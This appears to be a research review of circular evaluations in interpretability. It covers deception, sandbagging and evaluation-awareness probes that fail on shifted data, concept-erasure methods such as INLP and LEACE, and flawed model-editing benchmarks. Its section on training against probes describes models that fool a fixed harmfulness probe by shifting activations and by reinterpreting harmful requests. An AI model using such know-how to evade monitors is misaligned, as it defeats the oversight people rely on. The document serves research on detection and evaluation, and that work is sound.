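The alarm threshold can also be set wrongly without anyone noticing. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a deception probe that caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the detection rate was 73.2%.

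### Held-out items from the same template

If the test items follow the same pattern as the training items, a probe's score can be largely determined in advance, even if the researcher never uses the test items to make a decision. In this form of leakage, the probe may be detecting the pattern instead of the concept.

Bajwa and Poesio trained one of their probes on unfinished facts such as "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". Each fact appeared twice, once after an instruction describing the assistant as honest and once after one describing it as deceptive. The probe read activations only at the words of the fact, which were identical in both versions. But attention carries information forward from the instruction to those words, so a probe could get every item right by detecting which instruction the model had received. Three of their five probes had an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out facts,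 as one would expect whether they had detected deception or the instruction.

Testing a probe on a different subject doesn't necessarily make the evaluation less circular. *Rift* (2026) collected honest and lying answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. A probe trained on the geography answers perfectly separated honest answers from lies in the other two subjects. The paper warns that the probe may have learned a surface structure common to all the lies, and suggests a stricter test with a different format of deception.

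Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which the two explanations make opposite predictions. The system prompt contains a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a user who is either an ally or a rival asks for it. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite one. Jayabahu trained "truth" probes on conversations with allies, where the required answer is always the true bit.

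Jayabahu compared two such probes on Llama-3.1-8B, testing both on conversations with the same system prompt wording. The first probe was built from conversations with that wording and the second from conversations with a different wording. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally conversations. On the same set of rival conversations, the first had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true bit and the second had 0.986. The first probe behaved like a detector of the required answer and the second like a detector of the truth. Testing on more ally conversations would not have revealed this difference, however many were added.

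Mistaking one for the other can lead to a dramatic and wrong conclusion. Jayabahu also trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, but a probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. A reader who saw only the first result might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from its own activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a stored copy of the prompt, which states the bit, but neither explanation would mean that the information was gone.

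The same ambiguity affects research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. Researchers have trained probes to separate benchmark questions from users' messages, but benchmark questions also differ in format, often including lettered options. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested both kinds of prompt in both formats. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each probe classified as evaluation.

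| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Casual test prompts | Casual user messages | User messages rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and casual user messages | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The 98.8% is uninformative because Devbunova held out none of that probe's data for testing, and its 2,152 training prompts would be separable in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling. The 94.5% and the 0.0% for casual test prompts show that the probe was responding to format.

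Devbunova concludes that the probe in the second row did learn the difference between evaluation and ordinary use, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. The probe's test prompts came from the same four sources as its training prompts, so it may have learned to recognise the sources. When Devbunova gave it requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections written to test model safety, it classified none of them as evaluation.

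### Control tasks

Long before researchers used probes to look for deception, they worried about what probes learn. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) dates the heyday of probing to 2016–2019, when much of the work looked for linguistic structure. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked how much of a probe's accuracy came from the model's representation and how much from the probe's capacity to memorise.

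Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other categories. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always be category 17. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

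They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes were about equally accurate, but the neural network was also 92.8% accurate on meaningless tags in sentences outside its training data. It could predict these tags because most of the words in those sentences had appeared in training.

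Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer, 97.2% against 96.6%, which was usually taken to mean that it represents parts of speech better. But the second layer had higher selectivity, 31.4 against 26.0, so part of the first layer's advantage may have come from making individual words easier to identify.

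*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probing method that was 74.48% accurate on a control task, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on the real one. That gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption behind control tasks that a representation can't contain anything that helps with random labels.

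Random labels also don't control for a shared template. If Bajwa and Poesio shuffled the labels on their honest and deceptive pairs, the labels would no longer correlate with either the instruction or deception. A probe that only detected the instruction would then fall to chance on the control task and score as highly selective.

A better control keeps the suspected shortcut intact. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. This left the success rate at each position unchanged, so a probe that used only position would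 do equally well on the real and the shuffled labels. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels, with an average AUROC gap of 0.284 for the Llama model in the study and 0.263 for the Qwen model.

### Familiar data and unfamiliar data

A more direct way to check whether a probe has learned a template is to test it on data without that template. Several groups have done this since 2025, and most found that accuracy fell sharply.

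Bajwa and Poesio tested probes for three behaviours on data from other sources. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Roleplaying, a dataset in which the model plays characters with a reason to lie, and tested it on three other datasets. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied probes that detect harmful requests. Cooney and colleagues tested detectors, including two activation probes, first on models instructed to lie and then on models trained to conceal something.

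| Target | Study | Measure | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Bajwa and Poesio | AUROC | 1.000 | 0.706 (Roleplaying) |
| High-stakes situations | Bajwa and Poesio | AUROC | 0.993 | 0.774 (real conversations) |
| Sycophancy | Bajwa and Poesio | AUROC | 0.976 | 0.879 (arithmetic) |
| Concealed insider trading | Yoo and Skapars | AUROC | 0.936 | 0.706 (trained on Roleplaying) |
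| Deliberate underperformance | Yoo and Skapars | AUROC | 0.869 | 0.606 (trained on Roleplaying) |
| Lies | Cooney and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | 0.81–0.85 | 0.50–0.65 (trained lying) |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B | Wang and colleagues | Accuracy | 99.5% | 29.0% (HarmBench) |

For Yoo and Skapars, "familiar" means a probe trained on the target dataset itself.

The size of the fall depends on how much of the template the test set keeps. In AI Liar, Bajwa and Poesio's second test set for deception, the honest and deceptive versions again differ only in the system prompt, and their best probe had an AUROC of 0.992. In Roleplaying, the assistant's answer itself differs, and no probe did better than 0.706. Model size may explain some of this difference, since Apollo's probe on a 70-billion-parameter model had reached 0.964 on Roleplaying.

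HarmBench contains only harmful requests, so the fall to 29% there doesn't necessarily mean worse performance than guessing. A probe that called everything harmless would score 0% on HarmBench, and one of the probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama came close, with 0.5% on HarmBench and 94.6% on a set of harmless requests. Part of the failure could therefore come from a badly placed threshold, but accuracy at a fixed threshold can't distinguish that from an inability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

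Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence that their probes relied on phrasing. They removed the harm from harmful requests but kept the structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The Llama-3.1-8B probe still flagged about 79% of the rewritten AdvBench requests. When the researchers paraphrased the same harmless content, the probe classified 96% of the requests correctly. Simple classifiers that only counted words and short phrases were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, nearly as good as the probes.

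*The Illusion of Intent* reports a similar dependence on vocabulary in probes for malicious intent. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 when the researchers removed the most predictive words. Chance is 0.5, so the remaining text still carried a signal, but the probes usually ranked malicious examples below benign ones.

A probe can transfer poorly because the information is missing from the new dataset's activations or because the probe learned a direction that doesn't carry over. Yoo and Skapars found that the Roleplaying probe had the second problem, since probes trained on the new datasets did well. They split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training data vary most, and searched for a small set that transferred. With about 15 components, a probe trained on Roleplaying had an AUROC of 0.929 on concealed insider trading, up from 0.706. Yoo and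 Skapars call this an upper bound because the search used labelled examples from the target dataset. They also had a language model choose components without any target data, using descriptions of what each one seemed to represent, and the probe reached 0.881. The same method raised the score for deliberate underperformance only from 0.606 to 0.662.

Haller and colleagues added typos to true and false statements, translated them, or reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and then trained new probes on the altered text. The new probes also did worse as the text became less like ordinary writing. Retraining didn't fully restore accuracy, which suggests that the model itself was separating true from false statements less clearly.

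Lies that come from training are a harder case because researchers must first establish that the model is lying. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have hidden beliefs, such as a belief about the user's gender, which the models stated in their private reasoning but denied in their answers. The best activation probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. A language model that read the private reasoning scored 0.82, but the researchers point out that this is partly an artefact because they had verified the beliefs by finding them in that reasoning, which favoured a detector that read it.

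Some probes generalise to new kinds of data. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that truth probes generalised well across logical transformations and question answering, although *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found limited transfer for probes that sort statements into two classes. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict which capabilities a query calls for, using 220 queries written with misleading surface cues. The probes were 79.09% accurate, compared with about 62% for classifiers given only the text. Word counting can't explain that gap, so the problem with harmful-request probes does not apply to all probes.

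### What a good held-out score establishes

If a researcher keeps her test items out of every decision and her probe still does well on enough of them, she has ruled out chance as the explanation. She has shown that two groups of inputs differ in a way that a linear probe can read from the activations, and that the difference recurs in new inputs from the same source.

She hasn't shown which difference it is. Her score also doesn't show that training put it there, since even a network with random weights can support a better-than-chance sentiment probe. Nor does it show that pushing along the probe's direction would change what the model does. The choice of labels also limits the claim. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests may do so perfectly even if the model answers half of them. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) states this limit in its subtitle, "Harmful-Input Detection Does Not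 Validate Behavioural Safety".

How much this matters depends on what the probe is used for. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors, that they'll be one of several useful tools for catching bad behaviour, from a strong hope, that they'll support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector that responds to something correlated with lying can satisfy the weak hope, as long as the correlation holds in the conversations it monitors. That correlation can fail in ordinary use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long inputs and multi-turn conversations, so a company that tested its probe on short prompts would have to retest it once users started pasting in whole documents.

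## What happens when concept removal is judged by the tool that did the removing?

Sometimes a researcher wants to take a concept out of a model's activations, for example to stop a hiring tool from using gender, or to find out whether a model needs the concept for some task. The simplest method deletes the part of each activation that lies along the concept's direction. With an activation $h$ and a direction $v$ of length 1, the edit is

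$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v,$$

and the projection of the result on $v$ is

$$h' \cdot v = h \cdot v - (h \cdot v)(v \cdot v) = 0.$$

After the direction $v$ is projected out of an activation, the projection on $v$ is zero for every input and every $v$, including a random one. A researcher who defines the concept as the projection on $v$ will therefore always measure complete removal.

Suppose a model stores grammatical gender in two coordinates, with feminine words at $(1, 1)$ and masculine words at $(-1, -1)$. A researcher has found only the first coordinate, so she removes the direction $v = (1, 0)$, which moves the words to $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. Her metric, the component along the removed direction, is now zero for every word, but the second coordinate still separates the words by gender. Removing the difference between the two groups' averages, which points along $(1, 1)$, would have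 moved every word to $(0, 0)$. Her metric would have been zero then too, so she can't use it to tell whether she has removed the concept or only one copy of it.

### The gender direction in word embeddings

The best-known case of this error comes from word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied vectors of 300 numbers trained on Google News. Simple arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen", but it also produced the analogy in the paper's title.

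The researchers took the differences within ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he", and found the single direction $g$ that accounted for most of the variation among them. For a set $N$ of words that ought to be neutral, they defined

$$\text{DirectBias}_c = \frac{1}{|N|} \sum_{w \in N} |\cos(w, g)|^c,$$

where $c$ sets how strictly to count small values. With $c = 1$, the direct bias of 327 occupations was 0.08.

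Bolukbasi and colleagues' stricter debiasing method has two steps. It first subtracts each neutral word's component along $g$ and rescales the word to length 1. It then adjusts gendered pairs so that the two words differ only along $g$, which makes every neutral word equally close to both. Direct bias is then zero by the algebra above. They proved a similar result for the gendered pairs and noted that it follows trivially from the definitions.

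They also generated 150 "she–he" analogies before and after the edit and asked ten American crowd workers to judge each one. The majority saw a gender stereotype in 19% of the analogies before the edit and 6% after it.

This test is less independent than it looks, because the workers saw only analogies selected by a formula. The formula scored each pair of words by the cosine between their difference and "she" minus "he", and kept the pairs with the highest positive scores. After the second step adjusts "she" and "he", their difference lies entirely along $g$. The difference between two neutralised words is perpendicular to $g$, so their score is exactly zero. "Nurse–surgeon", one of the stereotyped analogies from the original vectors, therefore could not have made the new list, whatever the edited vectors still encoded about nurses.

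Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that bias could remain in the relations between neutral words, which they called indirect bias. In the original vectors, for example, "receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football". They reported that the edit moved "receptionist" down the list of occupations nearest to "softball". But they had no ground truth to measure indirect bias against, so they gave examples instead of a score.

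Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much of the bias was left. They tested the edited vectors and GN-GloVe, vectors that Zhao and colleagues had trained to concentrate gender information in one coordinate, which users could drop. For each set, they picked the words with the strongest gender bias in the original vectors and tried to recover that bias from the debiased ones.

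In one test, a clustering algorithm split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups without labels. In another, a classifier with a curved boundary was trained on 1,000 words and tested on 4,000 others. A third test counted the male-biased words among each profession's 100 nearest neighbours and correlated this count with the profession's original bias.

| Test | Bolukbasi vectors, before → after | GN-GloVe, before → after |
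|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match original bias | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Classifier accuracy on new words | 98.25% → 88.88% | 98.65% → 96.53% |
| Correlation for professions | 0.747 → 0.606 | 0.820 → 0.792 |

Chance is 50% in the first two rows. The "before" figures for GN-GloVe come from ordinary vectors trained on the same text.

So much survived because deleting $g$ barely changes which words are close together. It changes the dot product of two words $w$ and $u$ by only $(w \cdot g)(u \cdot g)$, before rescaling. For two occupations that each have the average projection of 0.08 onto $g$, that is 0.0064. "Nurse" therefore keeps nearly all its old neighbours, such as "receptionist" and "caregiver", and its gender association can still be inferred from them even though its projection onto $g$ is now zero.

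These tests don't show that all the surviving structure is harmful. "Football" and "footballer" are both male-biased, but their meanings would put them close together anyway. Gonen and Goldberg also chose the most strongly gendered words, which are the easiest to separate. They warned that a classifier for job applications could learn to favour men from such cues, but they did not build one. However, they did refute the claim that the edit had removed the gender information, since a classifier could still recover it for almost nine words in ten.

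### Removing every linear trace

If removing one direction isn't enough, a researcher can keep removing more. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel et al., 2020) introduced a method for this called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, deletes the directions the classifier uses, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It repeats this until no linear classifier does better than guessing the most common label.

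After 35 rounds of removal on another set of word vectors, the accuracy of a linear classifier at telling male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%. Removing learned directions also lowered accuracy more than removing hand-picked ones. A linear classifier was 54.4% accurate after ten rounds, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions taken from pairs such as "woman" and "man".

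Fitting nearly guarantees the 49.3% accuracy, because INLP keeps going until linear classifiers fail. Testing on held-out words can show whether the removal carries over to new words, but not whether the information has gone. A small neural network trained on the same edited vectors was still 85.0% accurate, and the correlation between professions' original bias and the bias of their neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. INLP did better on other nonlinear tests. Clustering no longer separated the words by gender, and a classifier of the kind Gonen and Goldberg had used fell to chance. If the researchers had run only those tests, they might have concluded that nonlinear methods couldn't recover gender either.

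*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated rounds with a single formula. The paper proves that linear classifiers can learn nothing about a concept exactly when every class has the same average activation. The method, also called LEACE, makes the smallest edit that equalises the averages:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Here $W$ rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance, $P$ picks out the directions that correlate with the concept, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that if the data are already centred and scaled this way, the formula reduces to deleting the steering direction.

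Equal averages are enough because researchers usually train linear classifiers with convex loss functions. With a convex loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is never lower than its loss at the group's average point. If two groups share an average, the classifier can't get a lower loss than it would by giving every input the same answer.

But groups with the same average can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose honest answers sit at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ and dishonest ones at $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, with equal numbers at each point. Both groups average $(0, 0)$, so a logistic probe trained on these points would give every answer a 50% chance of being honest. Multiplying the two coordinates identifies every answer correctly, because the product is $1$ for honest answers and $-1$ for dishonest ones.

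In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this gap in real data. They applied LEACE to four vision models' representations of face photographs, erasing attributes such as high cheekbones. The table shows the range of average AUROC across the models.

| Test for the erased attribute | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear probe, same data that LEACE used | 0.5 |
| Linear probe, new data | 0.538–0.554 |
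| Small neural network, new data | 0.863–0.903 |

The first score was exactly 0.5 in every run, as the theorem requires, so it could reveal a bug in the code but little else. The second could have come out badly, so it is evidence that the linear erasure mostly carries over to new photographs. Only the third tests whether the attribute was removed, and most of it remained.

Even a linear test can miss linear information if it pools different groups. He and colleagues also erased the presence of a chest tube from representations of 19,237 chest X-rays. A hospital might share such representations for detecting pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube with an AUROC of 0.886. After erasure, the linear probe again scored 0.5 on the data used for fitting. The best attack that used only the erased representations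 reached 0.804 on new patients. This is lower than the score from the diagnosis alone, but it does not establish that the representations contained no additional information about the tube.

But among patients with the same diagnosis, an attack reached 0.771 and even a linear attack reached 0.606, where chance is 0.5. LEACE had equalised the averages over all patients, which does not equalise them within each diagnosis. Ravfogel and colleagues had warned of the same problem in 2020, writing that a set of biographies might hide gender overall while a classifier could still recover it among the nurses.

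*LEACE* separately tests how erasing information affects a later decision, using a classifier that predicts people's professions from representations of their short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations reduced the gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the erased representations raised the gap to 0.158, undoing about two-thirds of the improvement without restoring any of the erased information.

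The paper also compares LEACE with an older method, SAL, by erasing information about parts of speech from every layer of a language model. Both methods guarantee that linear classifiers fail on the fitting data, so both would score perfectly there when tested with a linear probe. But LLaMA 7B's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the damage wasn't a general effect of deleting that many dimensions. *LEACE* attributes SAL's larger effect to collateral damage, and points out that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

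### Training a model against a probe

A researcher can also use a probe to change the model itself, for example by training the probe to detect harmful answers and then adjusting the model's weights to lower the probe's score. The score could fall because the model gives fewer harmful answers, or because it represents the same harmful answers differently. The probe's score after training would not distinguish the two, because training lowered it in both cases.

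*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares probes that stay fixed during training with probes that are updated as the model changes. The experiments on harmfulness used two models that comply with harmful requests, one of them a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. For a single probe with output $z(h)$, where a positive value means "harmful", the training penalty at each token was

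$$\max(0,\ 1 + z(h)).$$

The penalty disappears once $z(h)$ reaches −1, whatever the model is writing. A second term limits how far the model can drift from its original behaviour on ordinary requests.

When the probe was fixed, training soon moved the model's activations across the probe's boundary, but the model's answers remained quite harmful. Harmfulness fell substantially when the probe was updated after each training step. The researchers could tell these outcomes apart because they scored the answers to 100 harmful requests separately from the probe. They used those scores to choose which version of the model to keep, then tested it on 40 requests from another collection.

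Updating the probe made it a better training signal, but its score still wasn't an independent measure, because the model was being trained to lower it. New probes trained from scratch after training couldn't show whether the training had worked either. They separated harmful from harmless text about as well as in the original model, even though the model's behaviour had improved. Their accuracy showed only that the model still represented the difference, which is useful for monitoring.

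Reading the answers also showed that the retrained models rarely refused. Instead, they often reinterpreted a harmful request as a harmless one. For example, a request for a bomb-making tutorial produced a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas.

Training against a fixed probe doesn't always fail like this. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used a probe to choose the less toxic of several answers and trained Gemma-3-1B to prefer it. Toxic answers fell from 23% to 14% of the total. Afterwards, the probe used in training still had an AUROC of 0.977, two probes kept out of training averaged 0.938, and two new ones averaged 0.926. When they instead added the probe's score to the training penalty, 35% of answers were toxic, compared with 38% after the same training without a probe. The training probes also became slightly less accurate.

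Preference training may be safer because it uses the probe only to rank finished answers, so the model gets no direct signal about how to shift its activations. Wehner and Fritz suggest a related explanation, but they ran each experiment once and measured toxicity on only 100 prompts. The text classifier they used to measure toxicity had also labelled the probes' training examples. If that classifier misses some kind of insult, the probes and the final score may both miss it.

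### A probe that played no part in the edit

Researchers can reduce the problem by checking an edit with a validation probe, which is trained separately and used only for that check. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) built an evaluation around this idea. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, and sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". BERT's choice between "lock" and "locks" should depend on whether the subject, "boy", is singular or plural, not on the number of the nearer noun, "keys".

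The researchers trained the probes that guided the edits on 40% of their sentences, trained the validation probes on another 40%, and kept the remaining 20% for testing. In ordinary text, the two nouns tend to agree in number, so a probe for one noun's number may partly detect the other's. They therefore balanced the validation probes' training data to break this link, but left the link in the editing probes' data because people who use these methods often can't remove it.

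Each edit gets two scores. Completeness measures how far the edit achieved its aim for the target property, here the subject's number. Let $\hat{P}$ be the validation probe's prediction after the edit, $P^*$ the ideal prediction, and $\delta$ the total variation distance, which for a property with two values is just the difference in probability. For an edit that switches singular to plural or the reverse, the ideal is complete certainty about the new value, and

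$$c = 1 - \delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

For an edit that removes the property, the ideal is equal probability for each of its $k$ values, and

$$c = 1 - \frac{k}{k-1}\,\delta(\hat{P}, P^*).$$

If after a removal the validation probe still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the subject being singular, the distance from 0.5 is 0.4 and completeness is $1 - 2 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.

Selectivity measures whether the edit left other properties alone. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) It compares the validation probe's predictions for another property $j$, here the number of the nearer noun, before and after the edit:

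$$s_j = 1 - \frac{1}{m}\,\delta(\hat{P}_j, P_j), \qquad m = \max(1 - \min P_j,\ \max P_j).$$

The constant $m$ is the largest possible change from the starting prediction, so the score runs from 0 to 1. If the probability of "plural" falls from 80% to 60%, selectivity is $1 - 0.2/0.8 = 0.75$.

An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, and one that wrecks the whole activation may be complete. Canby and colleagues therefore combined the averages $C$ and $S$ over the test sentences into a harmonic mean, which they called reliability:

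$$R = \frac{2CS}{C + S}.$$

The table shows each method in BERT's final layer, at the strength where it was most reliable. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but pushes an activation to the opposite side of their boundaries instead of deleting the directions they use. RLACE is another linear removal method. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change an activation until a small neural network predicts the opposite grammatical number.

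| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Switch, linear | 1.000 | 0.716 | 0.835 |
| FGSM | Switch, nonlinear | 0.892 | 0.399 | 0.552 |
| AutoAttack | Switch, nonlinear | 0.843 | 0.369 | 0.514 |
| PGD | Switch, nonlinear | 0.734 | 0.390 | 0.509 |
| INLP | Removal, linear | 0.331 | 0.779 | 0.464 |
| RLACE | Removal, linear | 0.296 | 0.778 | 0.429 |

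INLP's removal would have looked complete when tested with its own classifiers, since the edit deletes every direction they use. But INLP's completeness score of 0.331 means that the validation probe's predictions were still about 33 percentage points from an even split on average. No method was reliable in every layer. The nonlinear methods performed best in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12.

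A validation probe can still be wrong, because it was trained on unedited activations and an edit may produce activations unlike any of them. This is a particular problem for removal, since no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, whereas switching a subject from singular to plural gives an activation that "boys" might have produced. The researchers suspect that this mismatch with the training data explains the low completeness of INLP and RLACE, so a low score may partly reflect how the probe handles unfamiliar inputs.

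A validation probe can also miss the same information that the editing method misses. The probes used for the table were small neural networks. With linear probes instead, INLP and RLACE got higher completeness scores, as expected if some of the surviving information was nonlinear. The ranking stayed the same, so the main result did not depend on the choice of probe.

It also matters whether the validation probe is trained on edited activations. Canby and colleagues kept theirs fixed because they wanted to know what BERT, which was also fixed, could still use. The hospital in the X-ray example faces attackers who can train new classifiers on whatever it releases, so its test needs to train new classifiers on that data too. If a new neural network recovers information about the tube, that would refute a privacy claim, but it wouldn't show that an existing model was using the information.

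Canby and colleagues also checked their scores against BERT's behaviour. Before any edit, BERT preferred the correct verb form in 98.62% of the test sentences. AlterRep, the most reliable method, reduced this figure to almost zero at most of the strengths tested. BERT was then consistently choosing the verb for the opposite number, which is stronger evidence than a fall to 50%, because general damage could cause a fall to 50%. For most methods and strengths, more reliable edits changed accuracy more, mainly because they were more complete.

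Part of this relationship is built into the comparison. A perfect switch should take accuracy to about zero, while a perfect removal should leave BERT at chance, around 50%. Switching methods could therefore show larger effects than removal methods even if both worked perfectly. The nonlinear methods also had their largest effect on accuracy at strengths beyond their most reliable setting. At those strengths they were almost fully complete but did more damage to the other noun's number. The behavioural test covered only the final layer, where the edited activation goes straight to the part of BERT that chooses the word, so it doesn't show whether the reliability scores predict behaviour in layers 1 to 9, where the methods ranked differently.

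## Can a test of the model's output be circular too?

Canby and colleagues backed up their internal scores by checking which verb BERT chose. Testing the output removes the algebraic guarantee, but the test can still be circular if the model has little chance to give a wrong answer. This has happened when researchers fed the model part of the answer, tested in the same format they used to build a steering vector, graded with the model that guided the training, or told an AI judge which concept to look for.

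### Two-thirds right without knowing the answer

Researchers use model editing to try to correct a single fact by changing a small part of a model's weights. Suppose a model answers "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" with "Albert Einstein", and a researcher wants it to answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" instead. Suppose also that each of the three names in the correct answer is one token.

Many editing studies score answers by teacher forcing, a technique borrowed from training. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", but the model predicts "Albert" as the first token. The test program replaces "Albert" with "Wilhelm" and runs the model again to get the next token. With that hint, the model may well predict "Conrad". The program then supplies "Wilhelm Conrad", and the model predicts "Röntgen". Two of the three predicted tokens are correct, so the model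 scores 67%, even though its own answer would have started with "Albert".

In symbols, if the correct answer to question $q$ is $y_1, \dots, y_K$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t], \qquad \hat{y}_t = \arg\max_w P(w \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The leak is in the condition on the right, which contains the correct earlier tokens. In ordinary use, the model has only its own earlier tokens, $\hat{y}_1, \dots, \hat{y}_{t-1}$.

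*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much credit an unedited model gets this way. The study used a second language model to compare Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a standard editing benchmark, with the reference answers. The model's answers disagreed with the reference on about 67% of the questions. On those, it got none of the reference answers completely right, but its teacher-forced token accuracy was still 37.6%. Accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where the answers agreed, so the score hardly depended on whether the model's own answer matched the reference.

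In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared the usual test with a more realistic one. They applied six editing methods to three models, using the standard benchmarks ZsRE and CounterFact as well as QAEdit, their own collection of 19,249 questions from existing question-answering datasets. From QAEdit they used only questions the model had answered wrongly before the edit. The usual test repeats the exact question used for the edit, applies teacher forcing, stops at the length of the correct answer, and counts matching tokens. In the realistic test, the question comes with task instructions, the edited model continues from its own words until it stops naturally, and a language model judges whether the answer is right.

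Average success fell from 95.6% in the usual test to 43.8% in the realistic one on ZsRE, from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact, and from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. Methods with similar scores in the usual test could also differ widely in the realistic one. On QAEdit with Llama-2-7b-chat, FT-M and GRACE scored 100% and 98.3% in the usual test, but 61.1% and 1.2% in the realistic one.

To find out what lowered the scores, the researchers changed one part of the test at a time on Llama-3-8b, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results, put in order, show how the success rate (in %) fell for five methods.

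| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| With task instructions | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| And without teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| And with a judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| And with natural stopping | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

In this order, removing teacher forcing lowered scores by 8 to 38 points, or 18% to 38% of each method's total drop. The share depends on the order. Without the task instructions, removing teacher forcing lowered scores by at most 14 points, because the edited models could usually produce the answer unaided when given the exact question used for the edit.

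Cutting the output to the length of the correct answer also gives the model information about that answer, and for every method except GRACE this affected scores more than teacher forcing did. Some of the text that had been cut was false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but some only repeated the answer, such as Röntgen's name several times. A user would still learn the right name from that, so part of the drop in scores without the cut may reflect models that can't stop rather than edits that didn't work.

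### English, not English

Even without teacher forcing, repeating the question used for the edit gives a score that is largely guaranteed by fitting. A popular family of methods finds the activation $k$ at the last token of the subject's name, searches for a replacement $m$ that makes the model produce the new answer, and then changes a weight matrix $W$ so that

$$(W + \Delta)\,k \approx m.$$

If the search for $m$ succeeds, the model will produce the new answer to that question, whatever else it has learned.

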